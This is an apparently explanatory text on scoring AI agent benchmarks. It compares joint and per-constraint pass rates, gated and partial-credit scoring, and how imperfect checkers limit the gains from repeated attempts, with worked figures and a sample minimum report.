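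Users can tell from version numbers which results they may compare. When the first number changes in Terminal-Bench, developers have to run their agents again. It changed for version 4.0 because the maintainers had changed the computing resources available to agents and removed tasks that the latest models always solved. They also repaired 19 tasks, including some of the checkers.

*DetourBench* has a stricter rule: any repair invalidates earlier runs. Every run records a hash of the task and of its shortest solution, and the analysis stops if either hash does not match the current version, so no one can accidentally average results from two versions of a task.

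Repairs can also bias a benchmark. If designers investigate only failures, they will mostly find false rejections, and each correction will raise scores. The models they used to find the faults may benefit most, because other models' good work may fail for reasons that nobody has investigated. Designers can reduce this bias by also reading a random sample of the runs that passed.

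## Combining the checks into a score

Once the checks work, the benchmark's designers have to turn the results into a score. Suppose an agent writes three travel plans, each of which must meet four constraints.

| | Budget | Hotels | Opening hours | Travel time | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Plan B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Plan C | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

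The plans meet 10 of the 12 constraints, so the per-constraint pass rate is 83%. Only one plan meets all four, so the joint pass rate is 33%. In general, for N plans, let nᵢ be the number of constraints that apply to plan i, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if plan i meets constraint j and 0 if it does not. Then

per-constraint pass rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ÷ Σᵢ nᵢ

joint pass rate = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ

If plan C had broken both constraints and plan B none, the per-constraint rate would still be 83%, but the joint rate would be 67%.

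The two rates can move in opposite directions. After the cost-cutting revision by Nimasha and colleagues, itineraries satisfied a smaller share of individual commonsense constraints, but the share of itineraries that passed every check rose from 25% to 35%.

A per-constraint rate also gives more weight to whatever the designers check most often. Tasks in ERP-Bench have between 29 and 208 checks, so one task can count seven times as much as another. About 63% of its checks concern customers' demand and sales orders, because the checker repeats those checks for every customer. An agent that entered the sales orders correctly but bought from the wrong suppliers could still get a high per-constraint rate.

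### Why the joint rate has to be measured

If a plan has a 95% chance of passing each of nine independent checks, it has a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of passing all nine. At 90% per check, the chance is 39%.

Real failures are not independent. If nine checks each fail on 5% of plans, the joint rate, meaning the share of plans that pass all nine, can be anywhere from 55%, when each check fails on different plans, to 95%, when they all fail on the same plans. If each check passes 90% of plans, the range widens to 10% to 90%, so the individual rates alone give only a very rough estimate of the joint rate.

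Failures on different checks tend to occur in the same plans when one mistake breaks several rules or when some tasks are much harder than others. They tend to occur in different plans when fixing one problem causes another, such as when a cheaper hotel is too far from the museum. In DVBench, 21% of the best system's submissions passed all five checks. Multiplying its pass rates on the five checks gives 14%, the rate expected if failures on each check were independent.

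Failures also coincide in the itineraries of Nimasha and colleagues. After the revision, 35% had no commonsense errors and 60% met every hard constraint. If the two results were independent, 21% would have passed both, but 35% did, the highest figure possible. Before the revision, independence would give 17.5%, but the paper reports 25% in one table and 20% in another for the same itineraries. Benchmark designers can avoid guessing how failures overlap by running every check on each plan and counting the plans that pass them all.

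### All or nothing, partial credit and gates

The strictest way to score a task is to multiply the results of its checks, each of which is 1 or 0, so a single failure makes the score zero. Gao and colleagues do this for most tasks in EngiWorld.

Weighted partial credit instead adds up points for each part of the task. In OmniStepBench, Liu and colleagues score some tasks on both intermediate steps and final outputs, weighting each by its practical importance. An agent can therefore earn points on a task it does not finish.

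A gate gives credit for quality only to feasible work. EngiWorld uses one for tasks such as making a part lighter. A design that meets every engineering constraint gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and any other design gets 0.

ERP-Bench combines a gate with some partial credit. Rana and Ivanov give 25% of the marks for constraints, 60% for optimality and 15% for traceability, which is mainly whether the agent's records link to the right transactions. If c, o and h are the scores out of 100 for these three parts, the total is

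0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h, if c = 100

0.25c, if c is below 100

Suppose one plan meets every constraint but costs 10% more than necessary. ERP-Bench's formula for cost tasks gives this plan an optimality score of 100 × exp(−5 × 0.1), or 60.7. Another plan costs less than the optimum because it breaks one of 50 constraints.

| Plan | Constraints | Optimality | Traceability | Total | Total without the gate |
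|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible but costly | 100 | 60.7 | 100 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Cheap but breaks one rule | 98 | 100 | 100 | 24.5 | 99.5 |

Without the gate, the plan that breaks a rule would easily score highest. The gate keeps every infeasible plan below 25, while a feasible plan normally scores at least 25, however expensive it is.

Two exceptions stop agents from earning marks for doing nothing. In some tasks, the agent must decide which customers' requests to accept, and it scores zero if it leaves every relevant record unchanged. Other tasks start with a broken plan and reward the agent for keeping its changes small. Changing nothing would otherwise score best on that measure, so the agent scores zero if it does not repair the plan.

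ERP-Bench uses a similar idea when a business has two aims in order of priority, such as using the fewest suppliers and then spending the least. A plan with the fewest suppliers gets at least 90 points for optimality, and its cost decides the other 10. A plan with three suppliers where two would do gets 33, however little it costs.

The weights still involve judgement. If an agent changes the records of unrelated customers, it fails a traceability check rather than a constraint. It would lose about two points on an average task, though a real business might consider this mistake worse than paying 10% too much.

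### For and against partial credit

The main argument for partial credit is that an all-or-nothing score gives little information when tasks are hard. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 33 design tasks in EngiWorld. Of the 231 runs, 169 scored zero, 53 got partial credit and nine got full marks. A zero could mean that a design narrowly missed one constraint or that the file would not open. An agent that improved from meeting two of eight constraints to meeting seven would still get the same score.

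The main argument against partial credit is that it rewards work nobody can use. Nimasha and colleagues' planning system scores itineraries on five qualities, and constraints count for only 10% of the total. Breaking a hard constraint takes 50 points off the constraint score, so an otherwise perfect itinerary would still score 95 out of 100 overall. The system rejects such an itinerary because it also requires at least 60 on each quality. However, a slightly over-budget plan can still pass, because the budget score falls gradually as the overspending grows.

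An average of partial scores is also harder to interpret than a pass rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 36.4 out of 100 on EngiWorld's design tasks could mean that about a third of its designs were perfect or that all of them were mediocre. Partial credit also gives a language model judge more chances to award points for work that was never done. In OmniStepBench, a second judge from a different model family reviews suspicious scores and keeps them or reduces them to zero.

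The joint pass rate is the better main score for someone choosing an agent to produce finished work. Reporting the per-constraint rates as well takes almost no extra effort, because the checker has to run the same tests anyway.

### Showing where the work fails

A benchmark can also report how many artefacts remain after each stage of checking. These are approximate figures for the 15,000 trials behind ERP-Bench's main results.

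| Stage | Trials left | Share of previous stage | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 15,000 | | 100% |
| Left a readable result | 14,400 | 96% | 96% |
| Met every hard constraint | 3,900 | 27% | 26% |
| Received full marks | 2,600 | 67% | 17% |

The 67% is meaningful only alongside the number of trials it describes, 3,900. Suppose one agent produces 90 feasible plans in 100 attempts, 45 of them optimal, while another produces 10 feasible plans, 9 of them optimal. The second agent has a higher rate of optimal plans among feasible ones, 90% against 50%, but the first finds five times as many optimal plans.

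Some results are neither a pass nor a failure, and each kind needs different treatment.

| Result | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | The plan costs $850 and the limit is $800 | As a failure of that check and of the task |
| Never reached | The file does not open, so the budget check cannot run | As a failure of the task, but not as a budget violation |
| Could not be decided | The checker runs out of time | Separately |
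| Not applicable | The task has no budget | Leave it out of that check's rate |
| Interrupted | The model's provider has an outage | Run it again, or exclude it and report how many |

ModelEquivBench's "unknown" verdicts belong in the third row. If 60 plans pass, 30 fail and the checker returns "unknown" for 10, the pass rate is between 60% and 70%.

Evaluators need to be careful when they mark a check "not applicable" based on the agent's work. For example, an agent should not be able to remove the hotel checks from its score by not booking a hotel.

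The counts should also add up. For the main part of ReviveBench, Liu and colleagues report 215 runs, of which 155 were valid, 37 stopped because of network or quota errors and six ran out of turns. That leaves at least 17 runs unexplained.

Recording how each run ended helps explain the failures. In EngiWorld, 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs ended when it declared the work complete, compared with 40% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini more often ran out of turns. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably benefit from checking its work better, while Gemini may need to work more efficiently.

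### Trying again until the checker says yes

Agents often make several attempts at a task and submit the first one that passes a check, such as a set of unit tests. This makes false acceptances much more important. Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are correct, and the check accepts all of these and 10% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, it accepts the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 28 accepted attempts, or 71%, are correct.

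More attempts cannot raise that figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, correct or not. In the example, a is 0.20 and s is 0.28.

| Attempts allowed | At least one is correct | The checker accepts something | The submission is correct |
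|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 81% | 58% |
| 10 | 89% | 96% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.9% | 71% |

A benchmark that scored the agent with the same checker would report 96% after ten attempts, even though only 69% of submissions were correct. The final score therefore has to come from a stricter checker that the agent could not use.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to decide which were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

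They also considered the harm done by a wrong program. If a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if attempts were free. The agent solves the easy tasks quickly, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where accepted programs are more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was low, the best number varied considerably between models. For the agent in the example, submitting anything is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2.5 times the value of a correct one.

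Iyengar later tested a related finding with up to 17 models on HumanEval, MBPP and a third set of programming tasks. Stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests more often. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. Both findings can hold because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. At the HumanEval rates above, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Because a checker's error rates depend on the model, designers should measure them again whenever they test a new one.

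False rejections matter less if the agent can try again. If a checker never accepted wrong work, it could reject half of the correct work and the agent would only need more attempts. If the checker also accepts some wrong work, false rejections lower the highest success rate the agent can reach, because a smaller share of the accepted work is correct. In the example, rejecting half of the correct attempts would reduce that share from 71% to 56%. An agent with only one attempt cannot recover from a false rejection. When Iyengar used a language model to filter single attempts at repairing software, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

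Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found a similar difference between the two errors when an agent has to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. The share of problems solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27% when the agent used a related model's past results to favour the problems most likely to be solved. Most of this gain remained when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but the gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are so common on very hard problems that accepting even a small share of them can produce more wrong submissions than right ones.

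### What a score should come with

Scores also vary by chance, so each agent should attempt each task several times. In ReviveBench, Claude Fable 5.1 rebuilt PyMOL, the old molecular viewer, in two of six runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed its only run. At Fable's success rate, a single run would fail two times out of three, so this result is almost no evidence about which model is better.

Repeated runs show how much luck affects an agent's score on a particular set of tasks, but not how well it would do on others. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) studied systems that sample several answers and submit the one a checker scores highest. With 64 samples, differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the submitted answer was correct. Reducing that part of the uncertainty about new questions would require testing on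 more questions rather than doing more runs.

Sarkar and Baichoo also warn against picking the best number of attempts from a graph and then quoting the margin of error for that point alone. The highest of the 64 points may be there partly by luck, so the margin has to cover the whole curve. For 100 questions, a standard method would need 192,000 answers to measure the curve to within about three percentage points, but they did it with 79,133.

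The table is an example of a minimum report. Its figures are invented and describe an agent that plans deliveries, with five runs on each of 200 tasks.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Final answer, if the task has one | The number of trips matches the key in 810 of 1,000 plans (81%) |
| Executability | A driver could carry out 950 of 1,000 plans (95%) |
| Object coverage | The plans include 5,880 of 6,000 parcels (98%) |
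| Per-constraint pass rate | The 950 executable plans meet 7,296 of 7,600 constraints (96%) |
| Joint pass rate | 700 of 1,000 plans pass every check (70%) |
| Checker errors | It accepted 3 of 60 bad plans and rejected 1 of 60 good ones |
| Variation between runs | The agent passed all five runs on 110 tasks, some on 58 and none on 32 |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the joint pass rate on similar tasks: 65% to 75% |

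The checker's error rates are uncertain. If it accepts 3 of 60 bad plans, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. A 5% rate hardly affects this agent's score, because most of its plans are good. It would matter much more for a weak agent. If the same checker accepted only 10% of an agent's plans, about half of the accepted plans would probably be bad.
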